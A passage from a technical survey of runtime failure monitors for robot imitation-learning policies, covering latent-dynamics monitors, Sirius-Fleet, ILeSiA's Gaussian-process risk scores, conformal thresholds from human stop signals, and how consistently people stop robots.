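*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this second defect feature collapse, in which an encoder without constraints can map familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same place. The paper describes it for Gaussian processes (statistical models that grow less certain away from their data) on latent codes, but it affects any latent distance. A policy's own encoder seems especially prone to it, since it is trained only to help predict the action. If no demonstration had a hand near the hole, nothing in the training forces the encoder to represent one. Limiting how much the encoder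 can stretch or squeeze differences between inputs reduces the problem. Even then, according to experiments cited in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, closeness to the training data in latent space is not enough to tell whether a prediction is correct.

### Predicting the next ten steps

An alarm based on the current image may come too late to prevent a failure. A latent dynamics model instead predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. Repeating this step predicts further ahead without the computation needed to generate images. *PATO* (Dass, Pertsch and colleagues, 2022) used the spread of these predictions, together with disagreement among several policies, to decide when a robot should ask for human input. This is useful when it is unclear which subtask a person wants next, but several futures can be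 possible without anything going wrong.

Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, judged the predicted states directly. Their system has an encoder, a policy, a dynamics model and a failure classifier that share one latent space. The first three are trained together. One part of the loss rewards the policy for reproducing human actions, and the rest trains the dynamics model as a variational autoencoder that reconstructs the next latent state. The dynamics model samples randomly, so it can predict different futures from the same situation. The encoder is then frozen while the classifier is trained.

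The classifier needs examples of failure, but collecting real ones can be dangerous. Liu and colleagues instead took the labels from human interventions, labeling the steps just before a person takes over as failures. HG-DAgger used takeovers to retrain the policy and to set a threshold on its uncertainty. Liu and colleagues also use them to train a separate network to recognize failures. This classifier has separate classes for failure, normal operation and human control. People often intervene in states that closely resemble failures, and separating human control from failure made the classifier more accurate.

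At runtime, the system predicts 200 futures of ten steps each, alternating between the policy and the dynamics model. It measures the distance from each predicted state to the nearest latent code in the demonstrations and calls a person if the average distance exceeds 0.06. Otherwise, it averages the classifier's output over the futures. If this average exceeds 0.6 on at least five of the last ten steps, the system also calls the person, who decides whether to take over. Prediction errors can accumulate because each predicted state feeds into the next. In an unfamiliar scene, the dynamics model also has to extrapolate, just as the policy does.

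Liu and colleagues ran three rounds of deployment on each of four tasks, retraining after each round. A person watched all of the first round to supply labels. These were the success rates with human help in the third round, with the number of interventions held equal across methods:

| Task | Dynamics model and classifier | ThriftyDAgger | PATO | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100.0% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 70.0% |
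| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 77.5% | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 92.5% | 57.5% | – | – |
| Gear assembly (real) | 82.9% | 70.0% | – | – |

On the real robot, the average advantage over ThriftyDAgger is 24 percentage points; the paper's headline figure of 40% is a relative gain. The other methods failed for different reasons. Policy disagreement caused false alarms because it rose whenever the gripper was about to open or close. ThriftyDAgger's estimate of success tended to rise as the task progressed, so a fixed threshold gave false alarms early and missed failures late. Reconstruction error, the score from the kitchen experiments, missed failed insertions because images of a peg in a tight hole and a peg beside it differ by only a few pixels.

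A separate test compared the alarms with the moments when a person watching the whole rollout took over. The score was the number of steps marked by both, divided by the number marked by either. The new monitor scored 0.21 to 0.32 and the alternatives 0.04 to 0.20. Even 0.32 is modest, since if the person and the monitor each marked 100 steps, they would agree on about 48. The comparison also favours the new monitor, because only it had learned from human takeovers. One person took part per task, so the classifier may have learned that person's caution as much as the signs of failure.

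In the two simulated tasks, combining the distance check with the classifier worked better than using either alone. The distance check detected broadly unfamiliar situations, and the classifier detected small mistakes at bottlenecks, which novelty scores tend to miss.

### Many tasks and a moving threshold

The 2023 system needed a new model for each task and retrained its latent space with the policy. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, removed both restrictions in a system named Sirius-Fleet. It trains one world model on many tasks by reconstructing images and predicting future latent codes, then freezes it so that the policy can change after each round without changing the codes the monitor uses. On every task compared, this shared model predicted future codes more accurately than a model trained on that task alone.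 Unlike the 2023 dynamics model, it predicts from past images only, without actions as input. Later safety filters also use a world model to block or replace dangerous actions.

Sirius-Fleet keeps a failure classifier trained on human takeovers, but it simplifies the distance check. Principal component analysis reduces each latent code to the few directions in which the training codes vary most. K-means clustering then groups the reduced codes, and the monitor stores the centre of each group. The score is the distance from a predicted code to the nearest centre, averaged over the imagined futures. Comparing a code with a few dozen centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every training image.

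The threshold loosens as the robot needs less help. It is the θ-th percentile of distances in validation data, with

θ = 95.2 − 17.7 · e^(−3.2r),

where r is the share of the work that the robot does without human control. (The printed formula has the human share in the exponent, but only the robot's share fits the paper's description and plotted curve.) When a person does everything, θ is 77.5, so 22.5% of validation codes lie above the threshold. When the robot does everything, θ is about 94.5 and only 5.5% do. Liu and colleagues fitted the curve to calibration rollouts and used it for all tasks.

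This rule saves human effort, but it could make a poor monitor worse. After the first round, people supervise only when the monitor alerts them. If the monitor misses dangerous states, people intervene less, r rises and the threshold loosens further, because the rule treats a low intervention rate as a sign of a good policy.

In tests on 12 simulated kitchen tasks and 10 real ones, success with human help stayed above 95% while the policies improved. The monitor's agreement with a person about when to take over varied much more by task. For setting a mug in a coffee machine, the distance check alone agreed with the person 85.1% of the time, and the full monitor 99.4%. For turning off a tap, the figures were 11.3% and 45.0%. A tap that the gripper has just missed probably looks much like any other tap, so unfamiliarity is a poor sign of this failure. Reconstruction error instead gave false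 alarms in these kitchens when pixels changed harmlessly.

Later papers reused the clustering step alone as a baseline. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues called it PCA-kmeans in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) and ran it with 64 centres. In 16 simulated comparisons, it ranked in the top three 3 times and never first. In 12 comparisons on real robots, it ranked in the top three 7 times and first once. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* includes a similar version. Both versions take their codes from the policy's own encoder instead of a world model, and they leave out the classifier trained on human takeovers because they assume only successful rollouts are available. Their results therefore measure only the distance check, on a different latent space, rather than Sirius-Fleet as a whole.

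## Safe and risky labels on compressed images: the ILeSiA system, 2024–2025

The monitor that Liu and colleagues built in 2023 had two separate checks, a classifier for failures that people had reacted to and a distance check for unfamiliar scenes. One formula can do both jobs. Vanc, Franzese and colleagues (2025), in *ILeSiA*, predict a risk for each camera image, add the uncertainty of that prediction, and pause the robot when the sum exceeds 0.5. The labels come from a person who marks images as safe or risky. (The name stands for "interactive learning of situational awareness".)

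A frame is risky if the person labels it risky. Most risky frames in the experiments show a fault, which Vanc and colleagues define as any condition that can make the task fail, such as a missing peg. A human hand in front of the camera also counts as risky. The score therefore covers both task failure and physical danger without distinguishing them.

### From one demonstration to labelled frames

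A person first guides the arm through a skill by hand. The robot stores this path relative to the object and replays it, so the camera near the gripper records similar images each time, even if the object has moved. No learned policy reacts to the images, so there is no policy uncertainty to measure.

The camera records 20 images a second. The 2024 version of *ILeSiA* shrinks each image to 64 by 64 grey pixels before an autoencoder compresses it. The 2025 version uses a latent code of 12 numbers and adds a thirteenth, the normalized time α, which runs from 0 at the start of the skill to 1 at the end. Time matters because the same image can be safe at one moment and risky at another. For example, if the skill is to open a door, a closed door is normal at the start but means the skill has failed at the end.

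The person labels frames as safe (0) or risky (1) with a keyboard or buttons on the arm. In the experiments, people checked one stretch at the beginning of each run, when the door should be closed, and one at the end, when it should be open. If a run contains a fault, Vanc and colleagues prefer to train only on the marked frames, since they can't tell exactly when the fault began. *ReAP* (2026) avoids frame labels. Its training target is 0 throughout a successful rollout and rises linearly from 0 to 1 during a failed one. This saves work, but a frame halfway through a failed rollout gets a target of about 0.5 whether or not anything has gone wrong by then.

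Labelling during real work also produces few images of failure if the operator stops the robot at the first sign of trouble. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), only 9–14% of the frames in failed attempts on a physical robot came after failure onset, because the operator had intervened, compared with 64–66% in simulated failures that ran to the time limit. Monitors reached an AUROC of only 0.70 and 0.60 on two physical tasks, compared with medians of 0.86 to 1.00 in simulation with equally few attempts. The paper attributes this gap to the missing frames, although the robot and the simulation also ran different policies. Vanc and colleagues staged their faults, so they could record as much of each as they needed.

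### Gaussian process regression

Regression means predicting a number from an input. Here the input x is the list of 13 numbers and the output is the risk. A Gaussian process (GP) keeps a probability distribution over many possible functions, whereas an ordinary neural network fits one function to the labels. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define a GP as a set of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. In ILeSiA, each variable is the risk of one possible frame. Before the GP is given any labels, every risk has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σₚ.

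Frames with similar codes have correlated risks, so a label on one gives information about the other. The covariance between two frames x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = σₚ² · exp(−½ · [(x₁ − x′₁)²/λ₁² + … + (x₁₃ − x′₁₃)²/λ₁₃²]).

Each λ is the length scale for one of the 13 numbers, roughly how much that number must change before the risk can change substantially. A number with a very long length scale hardly affects the result.

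One way to picture the method is to draw a great many random smooth functions and discard all those that disagree with the labels. At any new frame, the average of the remaining functions is the predicted risk μ, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty σ. A computer gets both directly:

μ = k*ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

σ² = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k*

K is the table of covariances between all pairs of training frames, k* lists the covariances between the new frame and each training frame, and y lists the labels. The term σₙ²I, a noise variance times the identity matrix, allows for noise in the labels. The mean is a weighted sum of the labels. The variance starts at σₚ² and shrinks more when the training frames give more information about the new one.

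ILeSiA's score is r = clip(μ + σ), where "clip" replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The score isn't a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of such frames lead to failure.

### A familiar frame and a novel one

Suppose the robot has to pick up a peg, and the training set has only two frames. One shows the peg in its holder (safe, 0) and the other shows an empty holder (risky, 1). Their codes are so far apart that their covariance is practically zero. Let σₚ be 1 and σₙ² be 0.01. The formulas then reduce to

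μ = k_risky / 1.01

σ² = 1 − (k_safe² + k_risky²) / 1.01,

where k_safe and k_risky are the new frame's covariances with the two training frames.

A familiar frame, again showing the peg in its holder, lies 0.2 length scales from the safe training frame. Its covariance is exp(−½ · 0.2²) = 0.980 with that frame and practically zero with the risky one, so the mean is 0. The variance is 1 − 0.961/1.01 = 0.049, so σ is 0.22. The score is 0.22, and the robot continues.

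In the next frame, a loose cable lies across the board. The frame's code is three length scales from both training frames, so both covariances are exp(−4.5) = 0.011. The mean is 0.01 and σ is almost 1. Their sum is 1.01, which is clipped to 1, and the robot pauses.

The predicted risk for the strange frame is almost the same as for the familiar one because, far from the training data, the mean returns to its starting value of 0, which is also the label for "safe". An alarm for such a frame therefore depends on σ. Since σ can never exceed σₚ, novelty alone can trigger an alarm only if σₚ is above 0.5. If σₚ were 0.4, the frame with the cable would score about 0.41, and the robot would carry on. In the 2024 version, Vanc and colleagues fixed σₚ at 1 so that unfamiliar frames would score close to 1. In 2025 they fitted it during training instead.

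*Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025) uses a Gaussian process as the policy itself, predicting the arm's next position from the current one. As the uncertainty σ approaches a limit, the controller lowers the arm's stiffness until the arm stalls and the teacher can take over. This monitor reacts when the arm leaves the demonstrated path, whereas ILeSiA's can react to an unfamiliar object even while the arm is on that path.

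### What a label changes

The formula for σ² contains no y, so the variance depends on where the training inputs lie and not on the values observed there, as the book's chapter *Regression* points out. After a pause, the supervisor looks at the cable and labels the frame safe or risky, and retraining adds it to the data. With all other settings unchanged, either label lowers the uncertainty for an identical frame from 1 to 0.10. If the label was "safe", the mean stays at 0 and the next score is 0.10, but if it was "risky", the mean rises to 0.99 and the robot pauses again. One label is enough, at least for a nearly identical image, which fits the claim by Vanc and colleagues that their system needs only one example of each new fault.

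Labels still affect σ indirectly, because the training procedure uses them to choose the length scales, σₚ and σₙ. The usual method maximizes the log marginal likelihood, the log-probability of the labels averaged over all the functions:

log p(y | X) = −½ · yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y − ½ · log|K + σₙ²I| − (n/2) · log 2π.

Here X is the set of n training frames. The first term measures how well the model fits the labels, and the second penalizes flexibility. If every label is 0, the first term is zero and the second favours making K as small as possible, which drives σₚ towards zero. A monitor fitted this way would label everything safe, including the cable.

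This is probably the problem Vanc and colleagues encountered. With only a safe demonstration to learn from, their estimator always predicted "safe", so they added all-black and all-white images labelled as risky. These add some 1s to the training labels, which helps keep the fitted σₚ large. The trick is workable but arbitrary, because the fitted length scales then depend partly on how the autoencoder encodes two images that no real fault resembles.

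The choice of length scales creates a second danger. The fit gives short length scales to numbers that help predict the label and long ones to the rest, so variation that has never mattered for the label has little effect on σ. But if a hand mainly changes the numbers with long length scales, σ will barely rise. The feature collapse described earlier could have the same effect if the autoencoder leaves the hand out of the code.

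### Tests on a task board

The experiments used a Franka arm and a board with a door, a peg and other parts from a 2023 robotics competition. The robot learned to pick up the peg, open the door and place the peg. Vanc and colleagues recorded 18 training runs, with at least one safe run per skill and deliberate faults in the rest. These "seen" faults included a missing or rotated peg, a door in the wrong state and a cable caught in the gripper. The researchers then tested the system on 90 more runs with these kinds of fault and on 30 with "novel" faults, such as tangled cables or human hands.

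The comparison model was an ordinary neural network with three hidden layers, trained on the same codes and labels. It output a risk estimate but no uncertainty.

| Skill | Seen-fault samples | Accuracy, GP | Novel-fault samples | Accuracy, GP | Accuracy, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick peg | 60 | 91.8% | 38 | 84.2% | 39.5% |
| Open door | 60 | 99.3% | 39 | 92.3% | 28.2% |
| Place peg | 60 | 94.6% | 23 | 73.9% | 52.1% |

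The two methods performed similarly on seen faults. On novel faults, the Gaussian process was correct 85% of the time and the network 38%. The network had learned only a boundary between safe and risky frames, so it could label a frame showing a hand as either one.

The experiment is good evidence that a classifier needs some check for novelty, but weaker evidence that the check should be a Gaussian process. With this covariance function, σ depends only on how far a frame is from the training frames, so it works much like the latent distances that earlier monitors used, with learned weights. The experiment didn't test a network combined with a plain distance check, which might have closed much of the gap.

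The novel-fault figures also seem to measure only missed faults, not false alarms. Vanc and colleagues describe the 100 samples as instances of faults. If all of them are, accuracy is the same as the true positive rate, and an alarm that sounded continuously would score 100%. The samples are also few. Even if the 23 samples for placing the peg were independent, the result would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 54% to 87%. They are not fully independent, because the 100 samples come from only 30 runs.

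The paper describes its detection of novel faults as reliable. Missing 15 of 100 such faults is acceptable if the consequence is a dropped peg, but a safety device for people who reach into the robot's workspace would have to miss far fewer. The overall figures don't show how many of the missed faults were hands and how many were cables.

The seen-fault tests include safe cases, since each run has a check at the beginning and another at the end. For the door, the monitor found every fault and gave one false alarm. One error in 60 checks would make the accuracy 98.3% instead of 99.3%, so the percentages probably refer to individual frames within the checks. They may also be somewhat too high for new runs, because Vanc and colleagues trained the autoencoder on all runs except those with novel faults. That apparently includes the 90 test runs, so the autoencoder would have been trained on the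 test images, though not on their labels.

A separate test on picking up the peg shows the effect of adding labelled videos. With one labelled video, the monitor missed the known faults but flagged hands, as the formula predicts when little of the space is familiar. With four, it reached 92% accuracy over 35 test runs and caught nearly every fault, so almost all the remaining errors must have been false alarms. About 690 of the 8,600 samples were wrong, an average of 20 per run, or one second of false alarm at 20 images a second. If these errors were spread evenly, the robot would have stopped needlessly in every run, but they may have clustered in a few. Adding a few of the unusual runs to the training set brought accuracy close to 100%, which is less impressive if those runs also stayed in the test.

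Vanc and colleagues also tested whether the score rises gradually by moving the door and the peg with an invisible thread in the robot's view. The score increased as the door opened and as the peg turned away from its trained orientation. The alarm sounded when the peg had turned more than 30 degrees, the angle beyond which the gripper could no longer pick it up.

### How many numbers to keep

The length of the latent code affects the autoencoder and the Gaussian process in opposite ways. A short code loses detail. With 12 numbers, the autoencoder often blurred the peg's rotation, because it was trained for overall pixel accuracy and a slight turn of the peg changes few pixels. Codes of 48 or 64 numbers captured more rotations, though still not every angle. Encoding whether a door is open or closed requires much less detail.

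A long code, however, makes the monitor uncertain about familiar frames, because the covariance formula adds up the squared differences over all the numbers in the code. For example, a new frame might differ from a safe training frame by only 0.1 length scales in each number. With the same noise variance as before and no other training frame nearby, the uncertainty is 0.35 for a 12-number code and 0.62, which is above the threshold, for a 48-number code. Fitting makes this worse. Vanc and colleagues found that with more than 16 numbers, the length scales shrank so far that the monitor was highly uncertain about nearly everything, including images close to the training data.

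They settled on 12, although in the 2024 version they had used 32 and reported that 12 was too few to reconstruct the peg's cable or the position of a slider. In those earlier tests, the ordinary network was also better than the Gaussian process at small details. It could detect whether the gripper held the peg even when a person could hardly make out the reconstructed image.

Vanc and colleagues also fed the ordinary network features from ResNet-50, a network trained to recognize objects in photographs, and got comparable results. Features from an earlier stage of ResNet-50 were better for spotting a held cable, and those from a later stage for telling an open door from a closed one. But the features came in lists of 256 or 512 numbers, far more than the Gaussian process could handle well.

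Poor compression also causes false alarms. In one test run, the autoencoder left the peg out of its reconstruction, and the monitor flagged the peg as missing even though it was in plain view. Vanc and colleagues recommend retraining the autoencoder with new images after each run. Retraining would also change the codes of old frames, so the Gaussian process would need refitting each time.

Small position errors remain hard for later monitors to detect. *RAFAIL* (2026) tracks the relationships between pairs of objects instead of compressing the whole image. It reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4% on three real tasks, but it could still miss slight deviations in an object's pose when they fell within the range of successful runs.

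### Beyond a replayed path

ILeSiA needs little training data because the robot replays a fixed path. At any given normalized time α, the camera view should be nearly the same in every run, so a handful of runs can cover what is normal. A diffusion policy may approach the peg from the left in one rollout and from the right in the next, and each approach would need its own safe frames. It would also be impossible to calculate α, which requires knowing how long the skill will take, because a learned policy that pauses to realign the peg has no fixed duration.

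Vanc and colleagues note that they didn't have to deal with changing light or a shaking camera in the laboratory, which also helped. In a workshop, evening sun could move every code away from the training data and stop the robot repeatedly. The supervisor could label these frames as safe, but the standard algorithm for a Gaussian process needs about n³/6 operations for n training frames, so doubling the number of labels multiplies the operations by eight. The existing sets had only 1,670 to 4,050 samples per skill, and training took 16 to 36 seconds. Scoring an image took about 35 milliseconds, fast enough for a camera that takes one every 50 milliseconds.

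A more serious problem is that ILeSiA treats every frame of a run as safe if nothing raises an alarm, even if nobody has checked the frames. If a hand enters the view and both the monitor and the supervisor miss it, the frames showing the hand are added to the training set with the label 0. In the earlier example, an identical frame would then score 0.10, so missing one danger makes the next one harder to detect. Sirius-Fleet's threshold had a similar weakness, as it loosened when people intervened less.

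In the published example runs, the robot continued after an alarm so that the score could be plotted to the end. The runs therefore show when the monitor would have paused the robot, but not whether pausing would have prevented a failure or an injury.

The threshold does not guarantee any particular rate of false alarms or missed faults. Vanc and colleagues chose 0.5 because it lies halfway between the two labels, and they found no benefit in tuning it or in using separate limits for μ and σ.

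## Human stop signals and a guaranteed miss rate, 2025

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) derived an alarm threshold that limits the share of dangers the monitor may miss, which ILeSiA's threshold of 0.5 does not do. A person watches rollouts of a policy and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The computer stores the state at that moment, which can be a list of positions and speeds or the latent representation of a camera image. While the robot works, the monitor measures the distance from the current state to the nearest stored one and raises an alarm if that distance is at most the threshold, r. The novelty monitors instead raised an alarm when an image was far from anything familiar.

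The person presses stop at most once per rollout, which is less work than marking frames or taking over the controls. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) could already limit a warning system's miss rate to a chosen ε with as few as 1/ε examples, but an engineer had to supply the numerical measure of safety. Feldman and colleagues get this measure from the person's stops.

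### Choosing the distance

The usual form of conformal prediction uses one part of the data to build the score and the other to set the threshold. Full conformal prediction uses every example for both, which matters when there are only a few dozen stops.

Suppose the person would stop a future rollout at state x. Together with the N stopped states x₁ to x_N, this gives N + 1 states, each with a distance to its nearest neighbour among the others. If the states come from independent rollouts of the same policy, and the same person judges them in the same way, the earlier rank argument applies. With probability at least 1 − ε, the distance for x is no larger than the k-th smallest of the other N distances, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉.

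There is a complication. The new state may become the nearest neighbour of some old ones and so change their distances, and the computer would have to recalculate them for every camera image. The paper's main theorem avoids this. Let αᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to its nearest neighbour among the old states alone. Once x joins them, that distance becomes

min(αᵢ, d(x, xᵢ)),

which is never larger than αᵢ. A threshold taken from the α's is therefore at least as large as the exact one, and the monitor catches at least as many unsafe states. The engineer can sort the α's once and set r to the k-th smallest.

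This shortcut causes no extra alarms when the distance is the same in both directions. The new state's own distance is never more than d(x, xᵢ), so if it is at most αᵢ, it is also at most the shortened distance.

Suppose a person stops four rollouts with the gripper 1, 2, 4 and 9 centimetres to the right of a hole. The nearest-neighbour distances are 1, 1, 2 and 5 centimetres. For a miss rate of 0.4, k = 5 × 0.6 = 3, so r is the third-smallest distance, 2 centimetres. A gripper at 5 centimetres is 1 centimetre from the nearest stop and sets off the alarm. A gripper at 6.5 centimetres is 2.5 centimetres from the nearest stop and doesn't, even though the person stopped rollouts on both sides of it.

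The guarantee also covers whole rollouts, even though the frames within a rollout are not exchangeable. The monitor can go a whole rollout without raising an alarm only if it raises none at the state where the person would have pressed stop, and the probability of that is at most ε.

### Twenty-five stopped rollouts

If N = 25 and the tolerated miss rate is 0.1, then k = ⌈26 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈23.4⌉ = 24. The threshold r is then the second-largest of the 25 distances, and the average miss rate is at most 2/26, or about 7.7%.

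For a miss rate of 3%, k = ⌈26 × 0.97⌉ = 26, one more than the number of distances, so the monitor would have to flag everything. With 25 stops, the lowest miss rate the monitor can guarantee is 1/26, about 3.8%, because the next unsafe state has a 1 in 26 chance of being the most isolated of the 26. A 1% miss rate requires 99 stopped rollouts. If the policy becomes unsafe in 5% of rollouts, someone would have to watch about 1,980 rollouts to collect those 99 stops.

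A safer policy can make do with a higher ε, however. If a share β of all rollouts becomes unsafe, the share that becomes unsafe without warning is at most εβ. After P watched rollouts, β is roughly N/P and the lowest certifiable ε is 1/(N + 1), so their product is slightly under 1/P. Watching 500 rollouts can thus support a limit of about one unwarned unsafe rollout in 500, whether the policy is good or bad. (This treats the estimate of β as exact.)

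### What the bound leaves open

Unlike a threshold set from successful runs, this one doesn't limit false alarms. The bound holds for any measure of distance, and with a poor one the flagged region may cover most of the states that good rollouts pass through. To reduce this problem, Feldman and colleagues also use states from rollouts that the person didn't stop. Their score becomes

s(x) = (distance to nearest stopped state)² − (distance to nearest safe state)²,

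and the alarm sounds when s is low. The guarantee still holds, because subtracting the second term amounts to using an unusual, asymmetric distance.

The bound also does not guarantee an early warning. An alarm counts as a success whether it sounds at the moment the person would have pressed stop or by chance at the start of the rollout. To get earlier alarms, the person can stop rollouts as soon as a collision looks imminent, or the engineer can store the state from several steps before the failure. Both choices make the stored states more like those in normal operation, so false alarms are likely to increase.

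The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of stops. When Feldman and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of 30 artificial unsafe points, the average coverage was within the predicted limits, but coverage for individual sets fell above or below the target.

If conditions change, the loss depends on how much the distribution of stopped states changes. With d as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions (0 if they are identical, 1 if they don't overlap), the miss rate is at most

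ε + N/(N + 1) · (2d − d²).

The printed theorem has the inequality reversed, but its proof gives the direction used here. If one in ten future stops comes from a kind of failure absent from the data and the rest are unchanged, then d is at most 0.1, and with 25 stops the limit rises from 10% to 28%.

In a simulated test with ε set to 0.05, Feldman and colleagues varied how often a drone started on each side of a room, which changed the pillars it hit. The miss rate stayed near 5% when the data contained crashes on both sides, even in very different proportions. When the data contained crashes on only one side, the miss rate rose as starts on the other side became more common.

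Changing the policy can cause the same problem. A simulated drone crashed in 52% of flights under its original controller. Keeping that controller out of flagged states reduced the crash rate only to 32%, because the drone now hit the corners of the obstacles, which the flagged region didn't cover. Using the original controller until an alarm and then steering towards a recorded safe flight reduced the rate to 14% over 50 flights. That is still above εβ, which is 5.2% when ε is 0.1, but εβ assumes that the drone never crashes after an alarm. In a test with 500 flights per setting, the crash rate was close to εβ.

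*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* adjusts the robot's uncertainty during deployment, whenever the person gives feedback, instead of having an engineer collect new stop signals after every change.

### Tests on drones

All these experiments used quadcopters (four-rotor drones), not robot arms. In the one most relevant to imitation learning, a policy used camera images to steer a simulated drone through a gate. The policy had learned to copy a planner that had access to the drone's full state.

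One of the researchers watched videos of 200 flights and stopped 45 that looked unlikely to pass through the gate. A stop therefore meant that the researcher expected the task to fail, not necessarily that the flight was dangerous. The monitor used images of 50 by 50 pixels with three colour channels, so each image contained 7,500 numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA), a nonlinear variant called kernel PCA, and an autoencoder each learned to compress these images to 400 numbers. All three were trained only on safe flights, because the guarantee requires a representation that doesn't depend on the stopped states. A fourth version used CLIP, a large pretrained image network.

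Feldman and colleagues repeated the test 20 times, each time fitting the monitor to 30 stopped and 100 safe flights and testing it on the other 70. The average miss rate stayed below ε with all four representations, which agrees with the theorem. However, the test was small. Each test set had only 15 stopped flights, so one miss changed the rate by 6.7 percentage points, and all 20 repetitions drew on the same 45 stopped flights. PCA and kernel PCA gave the fewest false alarms. A larger network may need more than 100 flights to learn a useful representation. Scoring an image took between 0.4 and 23.8 milliseconds on average, fast enough for most cameras.

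The scores were compared on the drone that crashed in 52% of flights. In this test, the simulator ended each flight at a collision, so the labels required no human judgment. A score using both safe and stopped states gave fewer false alarms than a score using only one kind. Distance from safe states did badly because new starting positions were often far from any recorded flight.

Most standard classifiers, such as neural networks and support vector machines, also did worse on the same 25 crashes. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) did about as well when trained with equal weight on crashes and safe flights. But it needed 10 crashes held out for calibration, which raises the lowest miss rate it can guarantee from 3.8% to 9.1% (1/11).

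To prepare for the real flights, one researcher watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 because the drone flew too close to a table or gate, or through a ladder. Feldman and colleagues set ε to 0.096 so that about 5% of all flights would become unsafe without warning. The real drone made 30 flights, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. It flew higher over the table and went around the ladder, which the original controller had not done in simulation.

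These flights tested the warning and the backup controller together, and the drone got its position from motion capture, not from images. They also can't confirm the 5% target, because even 30 flawless flights would be compatible with a true unsafe-flight rate of up to about 9.5%.

### From drones to robot arms

The proof does not depend on the robot being a drone. If a person stopped 25 bad rollouts of a manipulation policy, the monitor would have the same 3.8% limit on its miss rate. The experiments provide much less evidence about how often the monitor would raise false alarms on a robot arm.

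The monitor judges one state at a time, so it is better suited to detecting a drone approaching a pillar than a robot that has stalled. If a person stops a rollout because the arm has spent 20 seconds realigning a peg, the stored image shows an ordinary alignment, and later rollouts that are going well will produce similar images and set off the alarm. Adding the elapsed time or several recent images to the state might help, but the monitor would probably need more human stops to cover the longer state description.

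Feldman and colleagues assume that the set of unsafe states doesn't change with time, and leave moving surroundings to future work. The pillars don't move, but a hand can enter a robot's workspace from any side. If the hand is in a different place at each of 25 stops, the nearest-neighbour distances between the stops will be large, and so will r.

### How consistent are human stops?

The guarantee covers only the rollouts that a particular person would have stopped. If this person overlooks a quarter of the dangerous rollouts and the monitor misses a tenth of the rest, the total miss rate can reach about a third. The overlooked rollouts also enter the safe data, as they did in ILeSiA.

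People who watch recordings afterwards mostly agree on whether something went wrong. In *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, three annotators judged recorded episodes with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. For *RoboLineage* (2026), two experts using a written rubric labelled 500 rollouts and agreed on 97% of the outcomes, but only 91% of the phases in which the failure occurred.

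Agreement among annotators doesn't show that they saw everything, because they may all miss the same thing. *SafeStage* warns that brief contacts and small clearance violations are hard to see on video. Benchmarks can also leave out difficult cases. *SafeCasa* (2026) excluded 80 episodes that its annotators found ambiguous or hard to classify, but a monitor on a working robot can't skip such cases.

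People agree less on when a rollout becomes bad. *SAFE* (2025) describes the moment of failure as clear when an object breaks but ambiguous in other cases, so its annotators marked when they would have taken over. Huang and colleagues averaged the onset times of three annotators. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), four raters accepted 90.7% of the onset times a language model proposed for 76 failed rollouts, and all four accepted the time in 75% of rollouts. These figures probably overstate the precision of the proposed times, because the raters saw each time and could ignore small errors.

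The spread is much wider when people have to react live. Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Eyes*, asked 33 people to say "stop" when a robot made a mistake in a pick-and-place task. The robot moved with the same timing for everyone. When it went for the wrong object, people stopped it after 5.5 seconds on average, but the times ranged from 2.45 to 12.73 seconds. At 20 camera frames a second, the fastest and slowest stops would be about 200 frames apart. In another version of the test, the robot's eyes displayed the object it was about to pick up. Most people who seemed to notice the error early still waited for the arm to move before speaking.

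*CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026) measured caution in a similar way. A humanoid robot walked towards 41 seated people, who pressed a button to stop it when it came as close as they found comfortable. With its arms down, it stopped 62 to 66 centimetres away on average, but about a fifth of the stops left it more than 88 centimetres away. With its arms stretched forward, the average was about 98 centimetres. Part of that increase is the length of the arms, because the measurements ran from the robot's centre to the centre of the chair. The distances also reflect how far the robot travelled between the button press and the halt. At its speed of 0.4 metres a second, a half-second delay adds 20 centimetres of travel.

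People stop robots for reasons other than danger:

- The eight supervisors in *Q-OIL* (2026) tended to intervene when progress stalled.
- In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices who supervised an exploring robot waited for clear signs, such as the robot coming to a halt, and some people gave it a fixed time to sort itself out.
- Participants in *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) felt safer with a robot if they thought it was doing its task well, so a clumsy but harmless rollout may attract more stops than a smooth and dangerous one.

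Social pressure can delay a stop too. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a workshop in which an operator stopped a robot arm as it neared a dancer's thigh. The operator said "sorry" and later explained that she had worried about interrupting the dancer's fun and about whether she had pressed the button properly.

Many stops come late. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), people often corrected a robot arm only near the end of its motion. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a supervisor as acting once the robot's errors add up to a personal limit, which is higher for a distracted person than for a focused one.

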